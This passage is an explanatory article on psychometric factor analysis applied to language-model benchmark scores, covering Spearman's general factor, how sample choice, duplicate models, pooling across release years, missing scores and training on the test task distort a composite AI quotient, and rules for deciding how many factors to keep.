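# Measuring a General Intelligence Factor in Large Language Models: How to Build and Judge a Composite AI Quotient

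## What a general factor is and how it differs from an IQ score

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the difference in test-takers' scores on a varied set of tests. Psychologists developed the idea because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers now apply the same mathematics to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators run on many models. Several benchmarks analysed together make up a battery.

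When scores across a battery of tests rise and fall together, a single number can summarize them. A composite AI quotient is such a number, published as a measure of a model's general ability. Its name suggests a comparison with IQ that is easy to get wrong. The statistical work on human intelligence behind that comparison is more than a century old, and psychologists still disagree about what it means.

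### Spearman's correlations

The correlation between two tests is a number from −1 to +1. At +1, the scores fall exactly on a rising straight line, so a person's score on one test determines their score on the other. At 0, the scores have no straight-line relation. A negative value means that high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other.

Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, gathered examination results in four subjects from boys at an English preparatory school. He also tested how finely the boys could tell two pitches apart and obtained a ranking of their musical talent. For the 22 boys taking music lessons, the correlations were as follows.

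| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. A sample of twenty-two schoolboys is too small for the second decimal place to be reliable, but the pattern has appeared repeatedly since.

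Spearman also noticed that the values shrink, almost without exception, down each column and from left to right along each row, so the subjects fall into the same order whichever one is used for comparison. He concluded that different intellectual activities correlate because they are all "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He left open whether the common element was one thing or several, and he put off the question of its psychological nature.

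### From loadings to correlations

The modern version of the model starts from standardised scores, which have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. It treats each score as a sum:

score = loading × factor + remainder

Each test-taker has one value of the factor, which nobody observes directly. A test's loading measures how strongly its scores are tied to the factor. With one factor and standardised scores, the loading is the correlation between the scores and the factor. The remainder is the part of a score that is peculiar to that test, including measurement error. The remainders of different tests are assumed to be uncorrelated.

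The correlation between any two tests is therefore the product of their loadings. If three tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the first two must correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, the first and third at 0.48, and the second and third at 0.42. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance (the differences between test-takers) that the factor reproduces, which is 64%, 49% and 36% for these tests. The average of these shares, just under 50%, is the variance explained, and the rest of the variance belongs to the separate tests.

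Spearman squared his correlations in the same way. He put the correlation of Classics with general intelligence at 0.99, which leaves almost nothing specific to Classics. Music came out at 0.70, a split of 49 to 51 between general and specific, and telling weights apart at 0.44, a split of 19 to 81. These figures are higher than raw scores would give because Spearman first corrected for measurement error. He demonstrated the correction with a man and a woman who shot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The numbers they hit correlated at only 0.52 because both of them missed. The man's successive attempts correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 gives 1.00, as it should, since both were aiming at the same bands. Noisy scoring lowers a test's correlations with everything else, so a low loading can reflect either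 a noisy test or a distinct ability.

The product rule also makes the model testable, but only with four or more tests. Three tests have three correlations and three loadings, so in a case like the example a perfect fit is guaranteed and is not evidence for the model. Four tests have six correlations but only four loadings. If the model holds, the ratio between two tests' correlations with a third test is the same whichever third test is used. In Spearman's table, the ratio of Classics' correlations to French's is fairly steady, ranging from 1.02 to 1.16 across the other four measures. The ratio for Classics and mathematics varies more, from 1.22 to 1.47.

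### Components and factors

Many studies that report a general factor have in fact computed a principal component, which is a weighted total of the scores. The weights are chosen so that the total captures as much of the differences between test-takers as any single total can. This method assumes nothing about what causes the scores. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, 2014) compares such totals to the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which results from share prices and does not cause them. The factor model is a stronger claim because it posits a common cause of the scores.

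The two methods often rank test-takers in much the same way, but they report different percentages of variance explained. For the three tests above, the first principal component explains 66% of the variance, with loadings of 0.85, 0.82 and 0.77, while the factor explains 50%, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The component's figures are higher because it includes some of the variance specific to each test, which the factor model excludes. Even if three tests were uncorrelated, the first component would explain a third of the variance, and with five tests the minimum is a fifth.

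Real data show the same gap. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed experiments that gave IQ-style tasks to small groups of people working together. In the two original studies, the first component accounted for 43% and 44% of the total variance, but the average squared loadings were 31% and 22%. The two studies are therefore not equally good evidence for a general factor, although the first pair of percentages alone would suggest that they are. Percentages for language models need the same care, particularly when the battery has few tests.

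### Group factors and the human figures

A single factor never accounts for everything that tests have in common, as Spearman already knew. He compared two Latin exercises with two French ones and found that what the Latin pair shared correlated at 0.86 with what the French pair shared. He calculated that about 26% of what each pair had in common was specific to that pair. Later researchers found many such clusters. For example, vocabulary scores correlate more strongly with reading comprehension than with mental rotation of shapes (Kovacs and Conway, 2019). A factor shared by one cluster of tests is called a group factor, and typical ones are reasoning, knowledge, memory and processing speed.

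Because the group factors correlate with one another too, most psychologists now describe human abilities as a hierarchy, with single tests at the bottom, group factors in the middle and the general factor on top. This human general factor is usually called g. The main support for the hierarchy is John Carroll's reanalysis of more than 400 twentieth-century studies. According to Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, Carroll found positive correlations and a general component in all of them, including studies by researchers who had denied that there was one. The component accounted for around 40% of the differences in performance, sometimes more. However, Rowe and colleagues report that the archive of correlation tables behind the modern hierarchy often contains low, zero and even negative values. An isolated negative correlation therefore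 doesn't refute a general factor, in people or in models, and may only mean that one test is bad.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, give an average correlation between human tests of about 0.45 to 0.50 and a general factor that explains 40 to 50% of the variance. These two figures are nearly equivalent, because if every pair of tests correlated at exactly 0.45, each loading would be the square root of 0.45 and the factor would explain 45% of the variance. Some authors put the upper end of the variance explained at 60%, and the choice between extracting a principal component and a common factor could account for part of the difference.

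All such figures come from groups of people whose abilities vary widely. In *Factors of mental and physical abilities*, dynomight (2021) points out that if a researcher added a batch of 80-year-olds to a fitness study of 20-year-olds, the correlations would rise sharply because the older people would be worse at everything. Kovacs and Conway report that tests correlate less strongly in people of higher ability, so a single number describes those people less well.

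Different sets of tests give largely the same g, provided the sets are broad. A 2004 study by Wendy Johnson and colleagues gave one group of people three separate batteries of tests and found that the three general factors correlated almost perfectly. The follow-up, *Still just 1 g* (2008), used five batteries taken by 500 Dutch seamen, with many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. Nearly all the correlations between general factors were at least 0.95. The exceptions involved one battery of four very similar pattern puzzles, and the lowest was 0.77. Correlations are also lower for short batteries. In *Reliability and validity of the UK Biobank cognitive tests*, a general measure built from eleven brief, unsupervised tests correlated at 0.83 with one built from well-established tests, and a five-test version correlated at 0.74.

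Beier, Kell and Lang (2019), in *Commenting on the "Great Debate"*, conclude that the choice of tests matters. A battery heavy on acquired knowledge, such as the one the US military uses to place recruits, may yield a general factor quite different from one based on reasoning puzzles. Using only a few tests also often exaggerates the factor's importance. Both warnings apply to AI, where an analyst may have only four or five benchmarks, and several of them may test mathematics or code.

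### Pattern, rank and level

A general factor is a pattern in the scores of a whole population, while an IQ score gives one person's standing relative to a reference sample, called the norm group. By convention, the group's average is 100 and one standard deviation is 15 points, so a score of 115 places someone above roughly 84% of the group.

Converting a general factor score to an IQ-style scale takes one line of arithmetic. *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* extracted a first component from the tests taken in each of its samples (Mysore, Aberdeen and the UK Biobank study), standardised it, multiplied by 15 and added 100. Anyone can do this to any set of scores, including those of language models, and the result will look like an IQ. But when each sample supplies its own average, a score of 100 need not mean the same level of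 ability in two samples, and a model's 100 among models has no bearing on a person's 100 among people.

In discussions of AI, "general intelligence" commonly has a third meaning, a high level or wide range of ability. Ilić and Gignac note that computer scientists and the public usually take "artificial general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence. Krakauer (2026) writes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities.

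A general factor does not measure how high scores are overall. If every model in a study gained ten points on every benchmark, and none hit the ceiling, the correlations, loadings and variance explained would not change. Something similar happened with people when average intelligence test scores rose from generation to generation through the middle of the twentieth century. The causes of this rise, known as the Flynn effect, remain mysterious. Deary and colleagues stress that the rise does not undermine the tests as measures of differences within a generation.

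A set of weak models can have a very strong general factor, as long as some are weaker than others on all the tests. A single model would have no general factor, even if it excelled at everything, because the factor is calculated from differences between models. Finding that one factor explains most of the variance in benchmark scores is therefore no evidence that AI has reached human ability or is near it.

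### What one number could claim

Whoever publishes a composite AI quotient could be making any of three claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim is that the number summarises the scores in the battery. This can be checked from the battery itself, by measuring how much variance the general factor explains and how much correlation remains between tests once the factor is removed. dynomight tried this on published correlations for seven tests taken by 12,813 members of the US armed forces. Most of the remaining correlations were small, though not zero, so one number captured most of what the seven tests shared, but not everything about how well a person would do on each.

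A stronger claim is that the number predicts performance outside the battery, which analysis of the battery alone cannot establish. For people, the evidence is extensive, but the strength of the prediction varies by outcome. Deary and colleagues cite correlations of up to 0.8 between intelligence scores at about age 11 and national examination results at 16. The correlation with death from any cause over later decades is only about 0.15 to 0.2. Calling a score "predictive" therefore means little without naming the outcome. A general score is also not always the best predictor available. Beier and colleagues describe an analysis of 219 German adolescents and young adults in which general ability best predicted overall school grades, while specific abilities best predicted grades in particular courses, though the second result depended on the statistical method.

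The strongest claim is that the number measures one underlying ability, which exists apart from the tests and produces the scores. Neither good fit nor good prediction can settle whether this is true. Kovacs and Conway compare g to socioeconomic status, a composite of income, education and social standing. It is a useful index, but nobody has a high income because of their high socioeconomic status. They also cite a simulation in which no single system was at work in all the tests, yet a model with a strong general factor fitted the scores. Among people, the question is still open after 120 years. Deary and colleagues, who regard g as a solid statistical finding, say its cause is unknown.

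A single ability could have many causes. A commenter on dynomight's essay compares this to temperature. Sunlight, friction and chemical reactions can all heat an object, but temperature is still one quantity because its effects are the same whatever the source. By that reasoning, there would be evidence for a single ability if whatever raised it also raised scores on every test, in proportion to each test's loading on the general factor. Coaching that raised scores on only one test would not be evidence of a single ability.

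The difference between the last claim and the first two matters when a test has to be replaced. Van der Maas and colleagues explain that if tests reflect one underlying ability, a maintainer can swap one good indicator for another and still measure the same thing, though perhaps more or less precisely. If the number is only an index, it is defined by the tests in it, so changing a test creates a new index, even if the new one correlates highly with the old. Maintainers of an AI quotient must replace tests often, because leading models approach the maximum score on benchmarks within months or a few years.

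## Choosing the models and the benchmarks

A general factor comes from the differences between particular models on particular benchmarks, so the choice of models and benchmarks settles much of the result before any statistical analysis. Changing the models can even reverse a correlation. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table on which the company Hugging Face scored 4,576 freely downloadable models on six benchmarks. Two of the six are MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about written stories. Their rank correlation, which compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between them, is about +0.5 across the full table. It is −0.64 among 188 models with more detailed public scores, a group that over-represents well-known models. All fifteen pairs of benchmarks correlate positively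 in the full table, but six pairs correlate negatively in the smaller group, so the positive manifold depends on which models are included.

Psychologists can name the population their sample is meant to represent, but Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, doubts that language models form such a population. Developers may release only the models that did well in internal testing, and the set of available models changes much faster than any human population. Models also differ in size, a design choice that strongly affects most scores, and an analyst can easily mistake its effect for an ability. A factor therefore describes the models it was computed from, and readers need to know how the analyst chose them.

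### Near-duplicate models

Anyone can make a fine-tune by training an open model further on a small dataset, or a merge by combining the internal numbers of several models. The new models often score much like the ones they were made from. Kearns reports only 64 distinct architectures (internal designs) among the leaderboard's 4,576 entries.

A table of ten base models and fifty fine-tunes of each has about 500 rows. With 500 unrelated models, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of about 0.03. If the fine-tunes barely differ from their parents, the table holds little more information than ten models would, and the standard error is about 0.24. The correlation can also rise or fall depending on which families people copied most. Many copies of one model that is good at everything and another that is bad at everything inflate the general factor,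 while many copies of a maths specialist deflate it.

Researchers disagree about how much to prune. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, largely to remove redundant ones, whereas *AI Cartography* (2026) kept 4,281 and excluded only six entries with no valid size. Names are a poor guide to models' ancestry, so *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) instead compares their weights directly. Its tests reliably separated related pairs from unrelated ones among 21 models of one architecture, six of them trained from scratch and the rest descended from those six.

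That method can't be used when companies keep their models' internals secret, but the models' outputs still carry traces of a common origin. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes PhyloLM, a tool that uses a distance measure from genetics. It treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's reply as that gene's variant. Two models that often produce the same variants are probably closely related.

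Commercial models create another kind of duplicate, because one model often appears several times at different levels of reasoning effort. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed twelve benchmarks from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, using 96 such configurations with complete scores. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance reproduced by three factors, a measure that isn't comparable with the variance explained in other studies. With one row per base model, the sample fell to 89 and the share rose to 90.2%. Zhu treats the lower figure as conservative and keeps it as the main result. But removing seven of the 96 rows moved the share by almost 16 points, so neither figure is precise enough to report to a decimal place.

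### Narrow and wide ranges of ability

Correlations between benchmarks shrink when the models tested are similar, an effect called range restriction. For example, two benchmarks that both load at 0.9 on the general factor, and share nothing else, correlate at 0.81 across all models. Suppose an analyst keeps only a group of strong models, among which the factor's standard deviation is half as large. The factor's variance falls to a quarter, so its contribution to each benchmark's variance falls from 0.81 to about 0.20, while the part specific to each benchmark stays at 0.19. The correlation is now 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.19), or about 0.52. A saturated benchmark, on which the leading models all score near the maximum, causes a similar problem because its scores vary so little.

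How much this matters depends on the pair of benchmarks. On the leaderboard, BBH (a collection of hard reasoning puzzles) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects) correlate at 0.96 across all models and still at 0.88 among those with at least 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count measures a model's size. Sha and Zhao attribute much of the reversal in the correlation between MATH and MuSR to the different mix of model sizes in the two groups. However, after they adjusted for size, the correlation was still +0.32 in the full table and about −0.63 among the 188, so they suspect that selection or styles of training also contribute.

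Selecting models by total score, as a leaderboard's "top 50" list does, is especially risky. If an analyst includes only models whose average score exceeds some threshold, a model that is weak at maths gets in only if it is strong at something else. This rule alone lowers the correlations between benchmarks, possibly below zero.

The strongest models may also be more varied than those just below them. Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard by average score and moved a window of 500 models along it. In each window they calculated an effective number of dimensions, which is 1 if one dimension captures all the variation and 6 if six dimensions share it equally. This number fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 at the top. Range restriction probably doesn't explain the dip, since every window covers only part of the range. Sha and Zhao suggest that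 the best models came from more varied approaches to training. The leaderboard stopped taking submissions in March 2025, so today's leading models could show a different pattern.

Whether to include every model or only the frontier (the most capable models of the day) depends on what the score is for. A factor computed from thousands of models of all sizes shows how well one number separates weak models from strong ones. A buyer choosing between five leading models needs to know how those five differ, and the wide sample can badly overstate how much of that difference a single number captures.

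### Pooling models from different years

Because models improve quickly, a sample that spans several years has a very wide range of ability, which can produce a general factor where none exists within any single year. Suppose researchers test the same number of models in each of three years on two benchmarks. Within each year, scores on the two benchmarks are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 5. The average on both benchmarks rises from 20 in the first year to 40 in the second and 60 in the third.

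Within a year, the variance of each benchmark is 5² = 25. The yearly averages lie 20 below, at, and 20 above the overall average of 40, which adds a variance of (400 + 0 + 400) / 3, or about 267. The total is about 292. Only the yearly averages move together, so the covariance between the benchmarks (the variation they share) is also about 267. The correlation in the pooled sample is therefore

267 / 292 ≈ 0.91.

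With five such benchmarks, the first principal component would explain about 93% of the variance, yet a model's score on one benchmark would not help predict how it compares with its contemporaries on another. The 93% figure accurately summarizes the pooled scores, but it mostly reflects differences in when the models came out.

Real samples have this structure. Krakauer's models date from February 2019 to December 2025, and he writes that mixing eras inflates correlations because early models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything. One remedy is to analyse each period separately, which would give a correlation of zero in the example but makes each sample much smaller. When Krakauer split the models into four periods, the periods had three, eight, seven and four models with complete scores on four benchmarks.

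The other remedy keeps the sample together and removes the trend. The analyst fits a line predicting each benchmark's scores from release date, subtracts the predictions and runs the factor analysis on the remainders. In the example, this means subtracting 20, 40 or 60 from each score, and the correlation again drops to zero. Zhu applied the method to the 96 configurations from Artificial Analysis, where release date accounted for about half of the variance in the first factor's scores. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that drop ran from −5.3 to +32.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no effect or a very large one. With one row per base model, the drop was 24.1 points.

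Neither remedy reveals the "true" factor. If newer models really are better at everything, subtracting the trend removes that improvement, as Zhu acknowledges. Zhu's adjustment also assumes that progress is linear, so any curve in the real trend stays in the scores and can keep the correlations high. It makes sense to publish the results both with and without the adjustment, because each is useful for a different question. For choosing between current models, Zhu recommends comparing only those released at about the same time.

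### Breadth and overlap

The choice of benchmarks matters in much the same way. The usual advice is to make the battery broad, but labels are a poor guide to breadth. MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects range from the sciences to the humanities, yet Sha and Zhao found an average correlation of 0.95 between them, with mathematics and physics at 0.99. They also examined a benchmark of function calling, which tests whether models can call outside software correctly. Its 20 categories fell into seven groups, and questions about Python, Java and JavaScript tested nearly the same thing. BigCodeBench, by contrast, is labeled only as practical coding but separated models in more ways than any of the other 21 benchmarks they studied.

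Overlapping benchmarks inflate the general factor and change what it measures. If four benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.5, each loads at 0.79 on the first principal component, which explains 62.5% of the variance. Adding a fifth benchmark that also correlates with the others at 0.5 lowers the explained variance to 60%. If the fifth is instead a near-copy of one of the four, correlating with it at 0.96, the explained variance rises to 64%. The two near-identical benchmarks then load at 0.89 and the other three at 0.74, so the "general" factor gives more weight to whatever the overlapping pair tests.

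BBH and MMLU-Pro are such a pair on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard ranks models by a plain average, and when Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro from that average, the top model fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 ranks. Zhu's battery has some overlap by design, since two of its twelve benchmarks belong to the Terminal-Bench family, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer.

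Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, measured how much benchmarks from different fields agree. It used 15 benchmarks from its database, though its write-up also gives the number as 17. Each pair of benchmarks had scores for at least five of the same models. Epoch calculated rank correlations and sorted the benchmarks by hand into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories. Epoch cites this agreement as the motivation for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models on a single scale.

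The small difference between the median correlations, 0.79 and 0.68, suggests that a good maths model is usually a good coding model. But some of the correlations are based on very few models. In a ranking of five models, swapping two neighbours lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9, a change about as large as the difference between the medians.

Epoch warns about the effect of time range. Its scores for METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models so far apart rank the same way on almost any test. Its scores for Fiction.liveBench cover only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for rankings to differ. The medians of 0.68 and 0.79 mix both kinds of benchmark, so part of the agreement comes from the pooling effect in the three-year example. Epoch also reports a median correlation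 of 0.90 between the ECI and individual benchmarks, but a high figure is expected because the index is calculated from those same benchmarks.

### Missing and selectively reported scores

Few models have scores on every benchmark. In Krakauer's table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, only 42% of the cells have a score. Coverage is 77% for MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, and 21% for SWE-bench Verified, a newer test of software repair. Evaluators often haven't run older models on the newer tests, and they don't run newer models on the solved tests they have replaced.

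An analyst who wants complete scores has to discard models, and those that remain may be unusual. Zhu started with 548 configurations and required a score on at least eight of thirteen benchmarks, which left 421. Only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the final battery. Three of the professional-work benchmarks had scores for only 112 to 121 configurations, so the 96 mostly reflect which configurations the evaluator chose to run on its newest tests. Kearns dropped 181 of the leaderboard's 4,576 models for incomplete results, after finding no link between the gaps and a model's size, date or overall performance. Because the gaps looked random, dropping those models should have done little harm beyond shrinking the sample.

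Missing scores distort a ranking more when the gaps depend on the scores themselves than when they are random. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) shows this by hiding three quarters of the scores in a known table and ranking 30 models on the rest. When scores were hidden at random, the ranking correlated at 0.17 with results on held-out benchmarks. The correlation fell to 0.11 when high scores were more likely to stay visible, and to 0.07 when low scores were. All three correlations are weak, so the experiment is better evidence that such gaps make rankings worse than of how much worse they would make them in a fuller table.

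Developers have a reason to publish flattering results. Krakauer's scores come partly from developers' technical reports and model cards (the fact sheets that accompany a release), and Epoch AI concedes that such scores may be cherry-picked. To limit the bias, Epoch runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are favorable or not. It also requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an ECI score. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the ECI uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort. This avoids duplicate rows, but a model tested in many settings has more chances at a lucky result.

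Selective reporting can make the general factor look weaker or stronger. If developers withhold every low score, the remaining models are more alike and the correlations between benchmarks shrink. If they withhold only the scores that are unusually low for a given model, such as a poor coding score from an otherwise strong model, models look more consistent across benchmarks than they are and the correlations rise.

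Statistical correction has not solved the problem so far. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) used a standard method from economics to jointly model whether a score is reported and how high it is, using a large archive of published machine-learning results. Eight of the 13 fits failed. The other five gave inconsistent estimates of the bias, which was strongly positive for a pair of image-recognition datasets and strongly negative for machine translation. A reliable correction would need something that affects whether researchers report a score without affecting the score itself, such as a page limit.

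### Training for the test

Even a complete table of honest scores can mislead if some developers have prepared their models for the tests. The crudest form of preparation is leakage, in which test questions and answers end up in the training data and a model can recall the answers. Training on the test task instead uses questions of the same kind as the benchmark's, but not the benchmark's own questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) treats this practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and shows that it badly distorts comparisons between models.

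The researchers tested 56 base models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. At equal training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), models from after November 2023 beat older ones by an average of 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on relevant tasks, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the gap between old and new almost disappeared. On GSM8K, models also moved an average of 7.7 places in the rankings, and one moved 21.

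A further experiment suggests that the newer models' advantage comes from practice rather than memorised answers. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no advantage under the standard procedure, which selects the answer that the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. When the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's format, with lettered options, the newer models did clearly better. If they had memorised the answers, they should have done better in the original format too. Consistent with this, removing the lettered options from MMLU left no significant gap between old and new models.

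The effect on a general factor depends on how widely developers train for each type of task. Practice with multiple-choice questions raises scores on every multiple-choice benchmark, whatever the subject. If some developers provide more of this practice than others, those benchmarks correlate more strongly, and part of the general factor reflects familiarity with the format. Practice for a task that appears in only one benchmark weakens that benchmark's correlation with the others.

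The practice has since spread to agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for agents that work through a command line. The researchers compared each task with 3,251 test problems, including those of Terminal-Bench, and looked for copied passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This check can catch leaked questions, but it doesn't prevent task training, because the dataset is meant to give models practice at command-line work. In *Skill2Env* (2026), training on artificially generated tasks raised a model's Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores under all four of the software frameworks used to run it. The gain therefore didn't depend on one framework, but all four runs tested the same type of task. Such training would probably raise scores in both Terminal-Bench columns of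 Zhu's battery.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same task training before testing it. This requires access to the models and enough suitable data, so outside evaluators can't easily do it for most commercial systems. An easier check is to change the question format and see whether the models' ranking stays the same.

### Checking a published factor

Most of these choices leave traces that a reader can look for.

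| Choice | Usual effect on the factor | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Models from many years | Inflates it | Dates of the oldest and newest models, and a second result for one period or with the trend removed |
| Many very weak models | Inflates it | The range of model sizes and scores |
| Frontier models only | Deflates it | Any cut-off, especially one based on total score |
| Near-duplicate models | Either, with false precision | The number of base models as well as the number of rows |
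| Overlapping benchmarks | Inflates and tilts it | Pairs that correlate above about 0.95, and results without one of each pair |
| Missing or selected scores | Either | How many models have every score, and who ran the tests |
| Training for the task type | Inflates it for shared formats, deflates it for isolated ones | Whether rankings survive a change of format |

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models, with every loading above 0.76. Duplicate settings are less of a concern here because the study counts distinct models. Developers overstating their models' results is also not the main concern, since the scores come from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests. Release dates are a bigger concern because, in Zhu's sample from the same source, scores on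 all the benchmarks rose steeply together over time. If the 156 models span a similar period, a good part of the 75% could reflect differences between older and newer models, and the factor could be noticeably weaker among models released in the same few months.

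## Extracting the factor and counting the dimensions

To get a percentage like that 75%, the analyst standardises the scores, correlates every pair of benchmarks, and extracts a component or factor. The analyst then decides whether one is enough. This is harder than the calculations, which software does in seconds, and published studies of language models have kept anywhere from one to three dimensions.

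### From scores to components

Benchmark scores usually come as percentages, which bunch near 0 and 100. Analysts often stretch the ends of the scale by replacing a score p with its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). A rise from 90% to 95% then becomes a rise of 0.75, while a rise from 50% to 55% becomes only 0.20. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, explains that ordinary factor analysis assumes that scores have no floor or ceiling, but percentages have both. Standardising then gives every benchmark the same spread, so none dominates merely because its scores vary more.

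In an invented example, a battery has six benchmarks, three in maths and three in reading. Each loads at 0.7 on a general factor and 0.4 on a group factor for its subject. Two benchmarks in the same subject then correlate at 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65, and two in different subjects correlate at 0.7² = 0.49. The analyst sees only these correlations and has to infer the factors from them.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted total of the benchmark scores with the largest variance, then the one with the next largest variance that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The variance of each component is its eigenvalue. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the six eigenvalues add up to 6. In this battery, the first component weights all six benchmarks equally and has an eigenvalue of 3.77, or 63% of the variance. The second contrasts maths with reading and has an eigenvalue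 of 0.83, or 14%. The other four have eigenvalues of 0.35 each.

Factor analysis uses only the variance that benchmarks share, so it must estimate how much of each benchmark's variance is shared. The studies below use two methods for this, principal axis factoring and maximum likelihood.

### What a large percentage means

Suppose that K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r. The sum of their standardised scores has a variance of K + K(K − 1)r. The K comes from the benchmarks' own variances, and the rest comes from the correlations, each counted twice. A principal component must have weights whose squares add up to 1, so each weight is 1/√K, and the variance shrinks by a factor of K to 1 + (K − 1)r. Since the total variance is K, the first component explains a share of

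(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

For 12 benchmarks that correlate at 0.47, about the human average, this share is (1 + 11 × 0.47) / 12, or 51%. Finding that one component explains half the variance in twelve benchmarks therefore adds little to knowing that they correlate at about 0.47. As K grows, the share falls towards r, which is also the share a single common factor would explain. When the correlations are unequal, the true share is somewhat higher than the formula gives for their average.

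You also can't tell from the percentage how many dimensions there are. The average correlation in the invented battery is 0.554. If every pair of the six benchmarks correlated at exactly 0.554, the first component would still be 63%, but there would be no maths or reading group.

### How many factors to keep

An old rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a component should capture more variance than a single test does. The rule can keep too many components or too few. It would discard the contrast between maths and reading, which is real but has an eigenvalue of only 0.83. A strong general factor makes it likely that the rule will discard real components, because the eigenvalues have a fixed sum and a large first one leaves little for the others.

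The rule also retains components that reflect only noise. In a finite sample, unrelated tests correlate slightly by chance, so some eigenvalues always exceed 1. If 29 models had random scores on 27 tasks, about ten components would have eigenvalues above 1, and the largest eigenvalue would be between 3 and 4.

Parallel analysis accounts for the noise. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real one, and extracts their components. The analyst then keeps a real component if its eigenvalue exceeds a high percentage, usually 95%, of the random eigenvalues in the same position. This is a much better rule, but Ilić and Gignac cite an estimate that it finds the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases. It would also miss the maths and reading groups, because the second eigenvalue in random data is close to 1. It also treats the rows as independent.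 If many rows are near-copies of one another, the random tables should have fewer rows, which would give larger chance eigenvalues, so the usual threshold is too lenient.

### Testing a stated model

A confirmatory model can detect what these rules miss. The analyst specifies which benchmarks load on which factors, and the software finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. Four common indices measure the fit. SRMR is roughly the typical gap between an observed correlation and the model's value for it. RMSEA measures the misfit relative to the number of ways the model could have failed to fit. For both, values below 0.08 are conventionally acceptable. CFI and TLI compare the model with one in which no benchmarks correlate, and should be above 0.90 or, by a stricter standard, 0.95.

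These indices can disagree. A one-factor model of the invented battery implies a correlation of about 0.55 for every pair of tests, which is 0.10 too low for pairs within a subject and 0.06 too high for pairs from different subjects. SRMR is about 0.07, which is acceptable, but RMSEA is about 0.20, which is far too high. Both results are reasonable because one factor comes close to the correlations but leaves a systematic pattern in the residuals.

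A bifactor model describes that pattern by giving each benchmark a loading on the general factor and, where needed, another on a group factor. It also provides a useful coefficient, omega hierarchical, which is the share of variance in the simple total score that comes from the general factor:

omega hierarchical = (sum of general loadings)² / variance of the total.

In the invented battery, the general loadings add up to 4.2, which squared is 17.6. The total score has a variance of 22.6, so omega hierarchical is 17.6 / 22.6, or 0.78. The general factor explains much less of the variance in the separate benchmarks, 49%, because their individual peculiarities partly cancel when the scores are added. Omega hierarchical is therefore suited to judging how far a leaderboard's average reflects the general factor.

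### Three factors among early models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public evaluation. The models included GPT-3, its instruction-tuned successors and open models such as BLOOM. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, so by the formula a first component would explain at least 58% of the variance.

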